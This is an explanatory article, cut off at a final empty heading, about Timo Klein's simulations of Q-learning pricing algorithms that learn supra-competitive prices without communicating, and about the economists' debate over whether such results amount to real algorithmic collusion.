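# Timo Klein on collusion between self-learning pricing algorithms

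## Timo Klein and the question of whether algorithms can form cartels

Timo Klein is a Dutch competition economist. His best-known work is a paper on whether pricing programs can learn by themselves to act like a cartel, a group of firms that keep their prices high together instead of competing. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) let two such programs compete in a simulated market. He programmed each one only to maximise its own profit and gave them no way to communicate, but they often settled on supra-competitive prices, meaning prices above the level that competition would produce. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2021. Its title refers to collusion that pricing algorithms learn by themselves, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

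Sellers were already using software to set many of their prices when Klein took up the question. He cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry into online retail, in which a majority of retailers reported tracking competitors' prices. Two-thirds of those retailers automatically adjusted their own prices in response.

Klein wrote the paper as a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, where Maarten Pieter Schinkel supervised his research from 2016 to 2020. During that time he spent five months as a trainee with the chief economist's team in the European Commission's competition department, which investigates cartels and reviews mergers. In April 2020 he joined Oxera, a consultancy that advises companies, policymakers and regulators. Later that year he began teaching part-time at Utrecht University, where he became an assistant professor in 2023. In 2026 Oxera listed him as a managing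 consultant. The programme for a European Commission workshop that September, *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines*, lists him as project manager of a large study of mergers that Oxera prepared for the Commission.

Klein wrote about pricing algorithms between 2018 and 2021, in the paper and in several shorter pieces for lawyers and officials. Since then he has written mainly on mergers, abuse of dominance and other questions of competition policy. For example, *Market definition under the EC Market Definition Notice* (Barros, Klein and colleagues, 2025) discusses how authorities should decide which products compete with each other. His list of publications includes nothing on pricing by large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, so his published views on algorithms concern earlier kinds of software.

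### Why shops undercut each other, and how they might stop

Suppose two shops on the same street sell an identical kettle, which each buys wholesale for €20. Every week, a hundred customers want one. They will pay up to €30 and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge €30, each sells 50 kettles and earns €500 a week. If one drops its price to €29, it gets all hundred customers and earns €900, while its neighbour earns nothing. The neighbour then has the same reason to charge €28, and the undercutting continues until the margin is only a euro or two. Customers pay less, but the shops end up far worse off than they were at €30, although each followed its own interest at every step. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

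To escape it, each shop needs a reason not to take the other's customers. Suppose each charges €30 as long as the other does, and answers any cut by charging €21 for a week before returning to €30. A shop that cuts to €29 earns €900 in the first week but only €50 in the second, when both shops charge €21. Its total is €950, compared with the €1,000 it would have earned by keeping its price at €30. The cut is unprofitable, provided the owner values a euro next week at about 89 cents or more today.

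This is collusion in the economist's sense, in which firms keep prices high through strategies that reward a firm for holding its price and punish it for undercutting. Klein takes this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington. High prices alone do not meet it, since both shops might charge €30 simply because neither owner has noticed that customers compare prices. In that case, one experiment with a lower price would end the high prices, whereas collusion would survive it because the experiment would provoke the neighbour and lose money.

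The owners can arrive at such an arrangement in two ways. One way is explicit collusion, which rests on communication or agreement and is illegal. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) tells a version of the story in which two merchants meet in a tavern to plan a joint price rise, then drop the idea because the law forbids it. The other way is tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism. The owners never talk, but each watches the other's prices, learns over the months that cuts provoke cuts, and stops cutting. This is generally legal, even though in theory it costs customers just as much.

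### Three types of pricing algorithm

When firms let software set their prices, the result depends on the software. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, thought that much of the confusion in the debate came from people using "pricing algorithm" to mean different things, and he sorted the programs into three types.

Simple pricing rules change a price when something the seller can observe changes, such as a rival's price, the seller's costs or the stock in the warehouse. One example is "always one euro below the shop next door". Amazon and other platforms offer their sellers tools of this sort. Two rules can interact in ways that nobody planned. In 2011 one Amazon seller's program priced a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, 25 per cent above a competitor's copy each day, while the competitor's program matched prices. Together they drove the price up to as much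 as $23 million, though nobody would call that a cartel. A rule can also include a threat to retaliate against price cuts, but only if a person writes it in.

Static optimisation algorithms go further and estimate how profit depends on price, often by trying slightly higher or lower prices. They then pick the price with the highest estimated profit for the current period. Such a program may change its prices constantly, but it is static because its calculation leaves out next period's profit and competitors' responses. If it ran one of the kettle shops, it would compare €500 with €900 and cut its price. It would not take the poor week that follows into account, so no threat from the neighbour could deter it. It also would not carry out a threat of its own, because punishment means giving up some profit now to maintain discipline later. Klein bases the general claim that static optimisation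 cannot by itself lead to collusion on a 1990 proof by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

The proof assumes that the program has a correct model of its market, which it may not have in practice. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that programs which ignore rivals and treat their own seller as a monopolist can underestimate how readily customers leave, and so drift towards supra-competitive prices. Klein considered this a practical possibility, since commercial software often counts only identical products as competition. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2020 that prices can also rise because programs of the same design tend to run their price experiments in step when demand is not too noisy, and so fail to learn what undercutting would earn. Customers overpay in both cases, but no threat sustains the high prices, and a program that came to model its market correctly would undercut.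 Firms could also instruct their programs to maximise joint profit, but that would be collusion by people rather than by the programs.

Dynamic optimisation algorithms take future profit into account, including how competitors' responses will affect it. They rely on reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. A program of this type in the kettle shop would try €29, record a good week and then a bad one, and after enough repetitions lower its estimate of what a cut is worth. In the rival shop, it could also learn that responding to a cut brings the €30 price back sooner than tolerating one. It could therefore learn both parts of collusion, the threat and the restraint that the threat produces, without a programmer's help. In theory, only this type of the three could do so. When Klein began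 his research, lawyers and economists were already arguing about whether two such programs would in fact learn both parts in the same market and at the same time.

### The warning and the reply

Law professors started the debate over whether algorithms can form cartels. In his 2016 article *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, Mehra argued that software's traits make it better than humans at reaching prices above the competitive level without communication. He expected it to do growing damage because of a well-known gap in American law, under which firms that coordinate prices without communicating can escape enforcement. In the same year, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee published *Virtual Competition*, which brought the subject to conferences and into competition authorities' reports.

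Their warning covered several situations, which Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) restated in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, with a reply to their critics. Rivals may agree on a price and use algorithms to keep to it, or they may fix prices through an intermediary they all use. Few people disputed that either could happen. The case in which each firm separately programs its software to monitor and respond to its rivals' prices, knowing that higher prices will probably follow, was more contentious. Their boldest prediction, which Klein later tested, was that with better machine learning and sufficiently transparent markets, self-learning algorithms might arrive at tacit collusion on their own, without the knowledge or intent of the people who programmed them.

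Much of the case depends on speed. If the neighbour looks at the kettle shop's window once a week, a price-cutter gets seven days of extra sales, worth €400 in the example above. If software checks every day, the price-cutter gets one day, worth about €57, and if it checks every minute, the price-cutter gains almost nothing. Software might therefore sustain tacit collusion that would fail among human sellers.

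The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis replied in 2017 that close monitoring and quick retaliation help firms to enforce a collusive price but not to settle on one, and there are many to choose from. In the kettle example, the same threat sustains a price of €30, €28 or €25 equally well, because at each price a shop that undercuts by a euro finishes the two weeks €50 behind a shop that does not. The shops could also punish for a month instead of a week, or take turns at being the cheaper one. Many such arrangements are a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Plain competition, with both shops charging €21 every week, is also a Nash equilibrium. Under the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better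 off than punishment would.

The strategies must also be compatible. If one shop is aiming at €30 and the other at €27, the first will treat the second's ordinary price as undercutting and retaliate, and the second will retaliate in turn. Human owners could clear this up in a short conversation, but programs that cannot communicate have only each other's prices to go by, and a low price may be a punishment, an experiment or an attempt to win customers.

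Klein quotes two jokes that sum up the disagreement. Ezrachi and Stucke imagined two neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain) that run into a single Nash equilibrium in an online pub, where within milliseconds "a unique silent friendship is formed". In Kühn and Tadelis's corrected version, the networks run into a "multi-dimensional continuum" of equilibria and say "huh?" with unbelievable speed.

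The joke had evidence behind it from laboratory experiments in which people play the part of firms. Kühn and Tadelis, as Ezrachi and Stucke quote them, concluded that "coordination problems are hard to solve without communication, even in simple static games". Kühn and David Cooper found in 2014 that communication helps because players can explain how they understand the game and make clear that they mean to punish cheating. The sceptics thought tacit collusion between three or more rivals was unlikely, for humans and algorithms alike. In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), Schwalbe also drew on computer science research on cooperation between algorithms. He reported that it gave no more support than the human experiments did to the legal scholars' assumption that collusion would come easily, and he did not regard algorithmic collusion as a particularly relevant concern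 for the time being.

If the sceptics were right, the lawyers had much less reason for alarm, because algorithms would have to communicate to collude, and the law already forbids competitors from communicating about prices. Even the most striking theoretical result on the other side was consistent with this view. Bruno Salcedo had shown in 2015 that collusion between learning algorithms is inevitable under certain conditions, but he assumed that each algorithm can periodically decode the other's strategy. Schwalbe pointed out that one may regard such decoding as illegal communication.

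Ezrachi and Stucke answered that courts in Europe and America had seen lasting tacit collusion in ordinary markets with no sign of contact between the firms, and that authorities block some mergers because they expect it. This is a good reply to the claim that tacit collusion hardly ever happens, but it is weaker as an argument about software. Managers in the same trade share customs, a liking for round numbers and a sense of who usually moves first, while a learning algorithm that starts from nothing has none of these. Klein also conceded that every known instance of collusion with algorithms involved some illegal conduct by humans, though he added that the absence of observed cases was no guarantee.

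Theory did not settle the question either. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms will eventually find the best course of action when they learn alone in a stable environment. When two algorithms learn in the same market, each keeps changing the other's environment, so the proofs no longer apply. A few earlier simulations had produced high prices, but the researchers had not checked whether threats of retaliation sustained them. Klein therefore simulated two algorithms competing in one market, as Emilio Calvano and three co-authors were doing in parallel. Each algorithm was designed only to maximise its own profit, had no information about demand or the other's strategy, and could communicate only through the prices it set. Klein tested whether the algorithms would arrive at a high price and whether, if one then cut its price, the other would respond in a way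 that made the cut unprofitable.

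## Klein's experiment with two algorithms that take turns

### The market

Klein's simulation uses a market model from Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), in which two firms sell identical goods, produce them at no cost and take turns setting prices. Firm 1 chooses a price in odd-numbered periods and firm 2 in even-numbered ones, so each price stands for two periods. At a price of p, customers buy a quantity of 1 − p. They buy all of it from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. Prices lie on a grid of k equal steps between 0 and 1. Klein's main simulation uses k = 6, as Maskin and Tirole's examples do, which gives seven possible prices.

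| Price | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per period of a firm that charges this price and undercuts its rival | 0 | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.139 | 0 |
| Profit per period of each firm if both charge this price | 0 | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.069 | 0 |

Two firms that acted as one would both charge 1/2 and earn 0.125 each. Klein uses this joint-profit price as his upper benchmark. As with the €30 kettle, a firm can gain by undercutting this price. If it drops to 1/3, it immediately earns 0.222 and its rival earns nothing.

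The competitive benchmark is harder to define. If the firms met only once, they would both charge 0 or 1/6. Maskin and Tirole proved that patient firms that take turns do better than this even without a cartel. In some equilibria they hold a fixed price, because each expects the other to answer a cut with a price war. In others they follow an Edgeworth price cycle, undercutting each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the decline starts again. Each firm would rather the other made the jump, since the firm that jumps sells nothing until its next turn.

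Klein took the most competitive of these cycles as his benchmark. Prices fall one step at a time from 2/3 to 0, and the firm that finds its rival at 0 jumps back to 2/3. Each cycle lasts five periods, in which the two firms together earn 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, an average of about 0.061 per firm per period. Klein therefore treats that much profit as competitive and calls an algorithm's prices supra-competitive only if it earns more.

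Economists more often assume that firms set prices simultaneously, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did in the parallel study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Klein thought competing programs were unlikely to update at exactly the same moment or to be unaware of each other's current prices. Maskin and Tirole also offer some support for turn-taking. In their model, firms that could choose when to move, with each price still binding for a short time, ended up alternating.

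Turn-taking also makes the learning problem smaller. When a firm sets its price, its rival's current price still affects its profit, so a program that uses only this price can respond to a cut. If both firms move at once, a program can punish a cut only if it stores past prices, which no longer affect its profit.

### How each algorithm learns

Klein gave each firm a Q-learning program. Q-learning is a basic reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the rival's current price and the action is the firm's own new price. Each can take seven values, so the table has 49 entries, all of which start at zero.

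When its turn comes, the program finds the row for the rival's current price and usually picks the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks one of the seven prices at random instead, in order to learn what happens. It then collects its profit for that period, waits for the rival to move and collects its profit for the next. Only then does it revise the entry for the price it chose:

new entry = 0.7 × old entry + 0.3 × (profit now + 0.95 × profit after the rival moves + 0.95² × best value afterwards)

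The "best value afterwards" is the highest entry in the row for the rival's new price. Because each update uses this value, information about distant consequences spreads back through the table one entry at a time. The weight of 0.3 is the step size. A much smaller step size would make the program learn very slowly, and a much larger one would soon overwrite what it had learned. The 0.95 is the discount factor, which makes profit in the next period count for 95 per cent of the same profit today.

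Suppose the rival charges 1/2 and the program tries 1/3, a move whose entry in its table is 2.60. The program earns 0.222 in the first period. The rival then drops to 1/6, so the program earns nothing in the second. If the highest entry in the row for a rival price of 1/6 is 2.375, the new estimate is 0.222 + 0 + 0.95² × 2.375, or about 2.37. The entry for 1/3 becomes 0.7 × 2.60 + 0.3 × 2.37, or about 2.53. If the same thing happens again, the entry falls to 2.48. If the entry for staying at 1/2 is 2.50, the program then stops cutting its price, except when it picks a price at random.

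At the start every price is random. Klein made the probability of a random choice shrink steadily, to 0.1 per cent halfway through a run of 500,000 periods and 0.0001 per cent at the end. The probability halves about every 25,000 periods, so each firm sets roughly 18,000 random prices over the run. Most of the learning therefore takes place while the rival is still behaving erratically, and towards the end each program almost always follows its table.

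### Why a price cut can fail to pay

This hypothetical example, not one of Klein's runs, shows what the two tables must contain for a high price to last. Suppose the rival answers a price of 1/2 with 1/2 and any lower price with 1/6. A firm that holds its price at 1/2 earns 0.125 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, that stream is worth 0.125/0.05 = 2.5 today.

If the firm cuts to 1/3, it earns 0.222 in that period. The rival then moves to 1/6 and takes all the customers. At its next turn the firm goes back to 1/2, but it sells nothing for one more period because the rival is still at 1/6. Then the rival also returns to 1/2, and both earn 0.125 from the fourth period on. This is worth 0.222 + 0.95³ × 2.5, or about 2.37, so the firm loses by cutting. Cutting to 1/6 is worth slightly less, about 2.35.

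The result depends on how much the firm values future profits. With a discount factor of 0.5, holding the price would be worth 0.250 and cutting it to 1/3 would be worth about 0.253, so the firm would undercut.

Maskin and Tirole make the same comparison for one of their own equilibria, in which the punishment involves chance. Once prices have fallen to 1/6, each firm randomises between staying there and returning to 1/2, because each wants the other to raise its price first. Klein's programs cannot learn to randomise in this way, because each ends up with a single price to charge in response to each price its rival might set. He therefore looked for a plain Nash equilibrium, which does not require a firm's reactions to be the best possible at prices that never occur.

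To check for a Nash equilibrium, Klein froze one program's table at the end of a run and calculated the best possible response to it. He compared the value of that response with the value the other program had reached, then did the same with the roles reversed. If neither program could have done better, he counted the run as a Nash equilibrium. If profits were also above the competitive benchmark, he called it a collusive equilibrium.

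### What the programs learned

In the November 2020 version of the paper, Klein reports that 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium. The market price was constant in all 667, and in 241 of them it was the joint-profit price. In the other 333 runs, prices generally drifted down and then jumped up. Across all 1,000 runs, the programs were close to their best responses, reaching on average about 97 per cent of the value available to them. In 230 runs, one program earned less than the other.

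Klein then applied the forced-deviation test to the 241 runs at the joint-profit price. He made firm 1 cut its price, then let both programs follow their tables. Firm 1 earned more for one period, but its cut set off a downward spiral in prices that cost it more than it had gained. After a few periods the price was back at 1/2. In each run the price jumped back all at once, but the delay differed from run to run, so the recovery looks gradual on average.

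The loss is not surprising, because Klein had already established that neither program in these runs could gain by changing its strategy. The test shows the reason, which is that the rival responded to the cut by lowering its own price. The rival later took part in the return to 1/2. This is the pattern of punishment and reward that the economist's definition of collusion requires.

Klein's figures do not show which prices the other 426 collusive equilibria settled on. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), repeated the baseline with the same settings and sorted 1,000 new runs by the prices charged in the last 50,000 periods. The algorithms settled on the price that maximises joint profit in 25.2 per cent of runs, close to Klein's 24.1 per cent. The most common outcome was a fixed price of 1/3, in 42.0 per cent of runs. Another 3.3 per cent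 settled on 2/3, which is above the joint-profit-maximising price, and 29.5 per cent cycled between prices.

Customers pay a third less at a price of 1/3 than at 1/2, but each firm's profit falls only from 0.125 to 0.111. Average profits would therefore make the typical run look closer to a perfect cartel than it is for customers.

Siegieda does not explain why a run ends at one price rather than another. The temptation to undercut may partly explain it. A firm that cuts its price by one step immediately gains 0.028 if the price is 1/3, 0.097 if it is 1/2 and 0.139 if it is 2/3, and runs ended less often at the prices where this gain was larger. This does not explain why no baseline run settled on 1/6, where undercutting brings no gain. But at such a low price, a firm can profit by raising its price and waiting for the other to follow. Maskin and Tirole proved that, with patient firms and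 a fine grid, a fixed price below 1/2 can last only if it yields at least four-sevenths of the maximum joint profit. A price of 1/3 yields eight-ninths, but a price of 1/6 yields five-ninths, which is too little. The proof does not strictly cover a grid of seven prices, but the simulations agree with it.

### People in the same market

Human players had already earned high profits in this market. Leufkens and Peeters (2008), in *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments*, put students at Maastricht University in pairs and gave them the same seven prices to choose from. In one version of the game, the students took turns, and the game had a 2 per cent chance of ending after every round. The 15 pairs in this version earned an average joint profit of 8.44 per round out of a possible 9, not counting the first 14 rounds. Thirteen pairs held the joint-profit price.

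Klein acknowledges in a footnote that his programs did not outperform these students. The students also needed a few dozen rounds at most, while the programs had 500,000 periods. However, the students had read the rules, whereas the programs started with no prior knowledge.

Nearly all the students managed to coordinate, although they could not talk and did not know whom they were playing against. This also bears on the sceptics' argument that coordination is hard without communication. The design helped, because two firms choosing among seven prices have little to coordinate. Turn-taking seems to have helped too. When Leufkens and Peeters had pairs set their prices simultaneously, again with a random ending, joint profit fell to 7.38 and only seven of 14 pairs held the joint-profit price. Leufkens and Peeters suggest that a price is a more credible signal of a firm's intentions if the firm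 has to keep it for another round. The advantage of turn-taking disappeared when students knew in advance which round would be the last. Klein's market may therefore be relatively easy to collude in, for programs as well as for people.

### More prices and more patience

The equilibria depend heavily on the small number of prices. When Klein raised k from 6 to 24, which gives each program 25 prices to choose from, almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but they came from Edgeworth price cycles, in which the market price fell slightly in most periods and occasionally rose sharply.

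In Klein's cycles the same firm always makes the costly jump back to a high price, because his programs cannot learn to randomise, whereas in Maskin and Tirole's cycles chance decides which firm jumps. The other firm waits, undercuts the new high price and earns about as much as it would in a perfect cartel, or more. Its strategy is a best response, but the firm that always jumps could do better with a different one. With 25 prices the table grows from 49 entries to 625, so each program tries each combination far less often in a run of the same length. This probably helps explain why the firm that jumps doesn't find a better strategy.

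These cycles keep prices high without being collusive equilibria, so the abstract of the published article limits the finding of collusion to cases where ["the set of discrete prices is limited"]. A shop that prices its kettles in cents can choose from thousands of prices below €30, so the cycles may be the more relevant result for real sellers. Klein notes that the cycles resemble price patterns in retail petrol markets, which economists have often suspected of tacit collusion.

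Patience had the effect that theory predicts, up to a point. With low discount factors, the programs consistently learned the competitive outcome expected when firms ignore future profits. As Klein raised the discount factor, profits increased, but fewer runs ended in equilibrium. When he set it very close to 1, learning broke down because old estimates carried too much weight in the updates. This limits the model's realism, since a firm that changes its prices many times a day should hardly discount the next period.

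### What changes with memory

Klein also let each program consider its own previous price as well as its rival's. This raised average profits moderately, but each table now had 343 entries, and the programs took longer to learn and reached equilibrium less often. He concluded that the extra memory added little, because programs that take turns can punish a price cut without it.

Siegieda gave the two firms different memories. In each variant, one firm kept the baseline program, which takes the rival's latest price as input. The other firm's program took either no prices or both firms' latest prices.

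| Outcome (share of runs) | Both firms see the rival's price | One firm sees no prices | One firm also sees its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/6 | – | 74.2% | – |
| Fixed price of 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Fixed price of 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | – | 5.0% |

Giving one program a longer memory doubled the share of runs at or very near the joint-profit price and made cycles rare. In the remaining cycles, the firm with the longer memory earned 0.132 per period and the other earned 0.059. Klein had found little benefit when both programs had the longer memory, so the benefit may depend on only one of them having a larger table to fill.

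Removing one firm's memory also ended the cycles, but mostly by lowering prices. In about three-quarters of these runs the firms settled on 1/6, the lowest price at which they earn anything. This is expected in theory, because a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a cut. The remaining quarter of the runs are harder to reconcile with the economist's definition of collusion. If the firm without memory charges 1/2 regardless, the other firm could drop to 1/3, take every customer and face no retaliation. In 8.4 per cent of runs the other firm still charged 1/2, and the price stayed high because its program had failed to learn that a cut would be profitable.

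## Whether the algorithms really collude

Most critics of this research have focused on the parallel study by Calvano and colleagues, not Klein's. In that study, two Q-learning programs simultaneously set prices for similar but not identical products, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. Each program chooses from 15 prices and remembers the last price of both firms, so its table has 3,375 entries, compared with 49 in Klein's experiment. Each unit costs 1 to produce. Firms that met only once would charge about 1.47, and a perfect cartel about 1.93.

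Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each of 10,000 combinations of settings. Depending on the combination, the programs earned on average 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. In the combination they studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. About half of the two-firm runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Across all the two-firm runs, a program earned on average only 0.2 per cent less than it would have with a best response.

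Calvano and colleagues then tested the programs by forcing one to cut its price for a period. The other cut its own price too, and prices were usually back at their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to the old prices. They concluded that their findings "should probably ring an alarm bell".

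Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel gave the most detailed reply in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm. They wrote mainly about work by Calvano and colleagues but extended their conclusions to similar Q-learning studies, including Klein's. Schinkel had supervised Klein's doctorate, and the three thank Klein for helpful discussions.

### What a price war proves

Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the cartel one, so that they could list every possible strategy. Only three of the 16 form an equilibrium when both firms use the same one. The first always charges the low price. The second, grim trigger, charges the high price until either firm charges the low one, and the low price from then on. The third, win-stay lose-shift, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price if they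 did not.

Of 1,000 runs, 41 per cent ended with both programs playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 per cent with both playing grim trigger. Yet by the end both firms were charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Many of the high prices were therefore not supported by a collusive equilibrium.

A forced-deviation test can fail to reveal that a firm is missing a profitable price cut. Suppose firms A and B both charge the high price unless A undercut B in the previous period, in which case both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, a short price war follows and then the high price returns. A loses money overall, provided it values a euro next period at more than about 27 cents today. This looks like punishment. But A keeps charging the high price when B undercuts it, so B could profit by undercutting A in every period and fails to do so.

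Klein's best-response check would have caught this case, because B would have failed it. He also ran the forced-deviation test only on runs that had passed it, whereas Calvano and colleagues averaged theirs over all 1,000 runs, about half of which were not in equilibrium. The objection is therefore weak against Klein's 667 collusive equilibria, but stronger against his version with 25 prices, where almost no run passed the check.

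Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin forced a program in Calvano and colleagues' market to raise its price, and the other program responded with a price cut, according to *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025). This is also hard to reconcile with collusion, because a cartel member should welcome a rival's price rise, or at least have no reason to punish it. Pai and colleagues take the response as a sign of unstable learning.

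One of the runs that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full fits this finding. From any pair of prices other than the one the programs had settled on, they first moved towards low prices and then climbed back. The programs may therefore respond to any change from the settled prices with a price war. This would still deter undercutting, because a firm that cut its price would lose money, but the programs would not be distinguishing cheating from other changes. Klein wrote that his programs learn strategies that "have the effect of reward-punishment", which is consistent with this possibility. He reports forced price cuts but no forced rises, so it is unknown whether his programs would respond to a rise in the same way.

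### High prices without a threat

High prices can also result from the way a program learns. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) gives the example of a firm that charges $7 while its rival charges $8. The Q-learning programs in this debate would revise only their estimate for $7. A program with some information about the market could also calculate what $6 would have earned and revise that estimate too.

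Asker and colleagues compared both kinds of program in a market where two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to produce and customers pay up to 10. The programs gave no weight to future profit, so no threat could influence them. Those that learned from every possible price soon charged just over 2, while those that learned only from the price they had charged settled far above that. They got stuck when both rated the same high price best and later results changed neither rating.

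Random experimentation did little to correct this. Building in the fact that customers buy less at higher prices helped much more. When Asker and colleagues made the programs value future profit, even those that learned from every price set prices above the competitive level, though well below those of the other programs. Threats of punishment explained part of the increase, but a significant part had other causes.

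Klein's programs learn only from the prices they charge, so they too could fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. His results give some reason to think that this was not the main cause of their high prices. When he set a low discount factor, the programs consistently learned to compete, which they would not have done if they generally failed in this way. Each program also makes more than 350 random choices per table entry. But Klein did not test programs that learn from prices they have not charged, and work by Asker and colleagues suggests that such programs would settle on lower prices.

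Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that this kind of mistake can keep prices high permanently. In their model, any number of firms set prices simultaneously, remember the last period's prices, experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price they rate best. Suppose all table entries start at zero and, by chance, all the firms charge the same high price while experimenting. That price earns a profit, so its entry rises above zero while the others stay at zero. Every firm keeps charging the high price after the experiments end because none has ever tried undercutting.

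This has a positive probability, and Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound for it. Their argument works for any price that earns a profit, including the competitive one, so the outcome depends on which prices the firms happen to try. The simplest resulting strategy is to always charge the high price. They call this "naive collusion" and show that it is generally not an equilibrium. They also describe the tables that lead programs to play grim trigger instead, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

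Klein's tables start at zero too, but this path doesn't describe his runs well. His programs try undercutting hundreds of times, and in two-thirds of the runs they reach strategies that neither could improve on.

### Half a million periods

The objection about time applies fully to Klein. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm cares very little about the distant future. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that in Calvano and colleagues' market, everything after period 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to the total value of a firm's profits. The programs in that market needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Klein used the same discount factor and 500,000 periods. Under his schedule for experimentation, the first 165 prices in the market would usually all be random. The profits from collusion come far too late to matter to the discounted profits that his programs are built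 to maximise.

A higher discount factor does not solve the problem. At 0.999975, the first 400,000 periods would matter, but Klein had found that Q-learning breaks down when the discount factor is so close to 1. In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero.

500,000 periods would take just under a year if firms changed a price every minute, and about 1,370 years if they changed one every day. The programs would be experimenting on real customers throughout.

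Early profits can also be mistaken for a sign of collusion. Random prices in Calvano and colleagues' market average 1.70, well above the competitive 1.47, so the programs earn more than competitive firms before they have learned anything. The effect is smaller in Klein's market, where two firms picking at random from his seven prices would each earn about 0.069 per period, compared with his competitive benchmark of 0.061. This does not affect his results, because he measured profits at the end of each run, when random choices had almost stopped.

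A firm would also need a reason to use such a slow learner. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known method that keeps a running score for each price and picks high-scoring prices more often. They measured profits on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning programs earned 0.49 each. When one firm switched to Exp3, it earned 0.62 and the firm still using Q-learning earned 0.26. Choosing a program is thus also a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has a reason to abandon the program that might eventually collude.

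However, this comparison covered only about the first 85,000 periods, and by the end the Q-learning program was still choosing roughly 70 per cent of its prices at random. It shows how badly such a program does while it is learning. Klein's best-response check applies to programs that have finished learning, and in two-thirds of his runs, no other method could have earned more against the finished program, as long as that program kept to its strategy.

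Den Boer and colleagues also objected that both firms start the same program at the same moment with the same settings, which looks more like an arrangement than an accident. Klein's baseline has this feature. He found similar results when the two programs had different step sizes, and Siegieda's later simulations produced high prices when the programs had different memories, but the programs still started together in both cases. Another complaint applies to Calvano and colleagues, who filled in the starting tables with profits that the firms were not supposed to know, but not to Klein, whose tables start empty.

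The 2022 working paper stated that Q-learning "has not been shown to collude", although more than 40 per cent of its two-price runs ended in collusive equilibria. The abstract of the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* later accepted is more exact. It says that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective", and that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. On this account, Klein's result is possible but unlikely to matter in practice.

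### Klein's own limits and replies

Klein presents Q-learning as a proof of concept. He doubts that any firm's pricing software relies on it alone, because it needs a long period of costly experimentation, may have to relearn when a competitor enters or when costs or demand shift, and has no guaranteed outcome. Calvano and colleagues' results support his worry about changing markets. When one firm entered and left at random, fewer than 10 per cent of their runs ended in equilibrium. In 2020 Klein judged that immediate concern about algorithmic collusion would be overblown.

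He also suggested that firms could get around the limits by training their programs in a simulated market before using them in a real one, as developers do with programs for board games and self-driving cars. Den Boer and colleagues replied that the rules of a board game are known, whereas a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

Collusion also weakens when the programs face new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with opponents from other training runs, the programs' share of the cartel's extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, because each had learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. They then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the learning needed in the real market, but it would still take thousands of periods.

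Klein's other suggestion was to give the program more structure, such as a model of demand or of how competitors learn. This should speed up learning but could weaken the result. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, giving the algorithms a little knowledge of demand lowered prices.

More powerful methods have not clearly restored collusion either. Pai and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Deng, Schiffer and Bichler compared several methods that replace the table with a neural network. These programs usually ended up at competitive prices or in unstable cycles, and none of them credibly punished price cuts.

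Den Boer and colleagues still believe that a practical colluding algorithm is possible, and den Boer has helped to design two. They expect such an algorithm to need one part that looks for a collusive price, another that competes, and a rule for switching between them. This differs considerably from Klein's case, in which the programmer sets profit as the only goal and the program learns the threat by itself.

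### People and other kinds of agent

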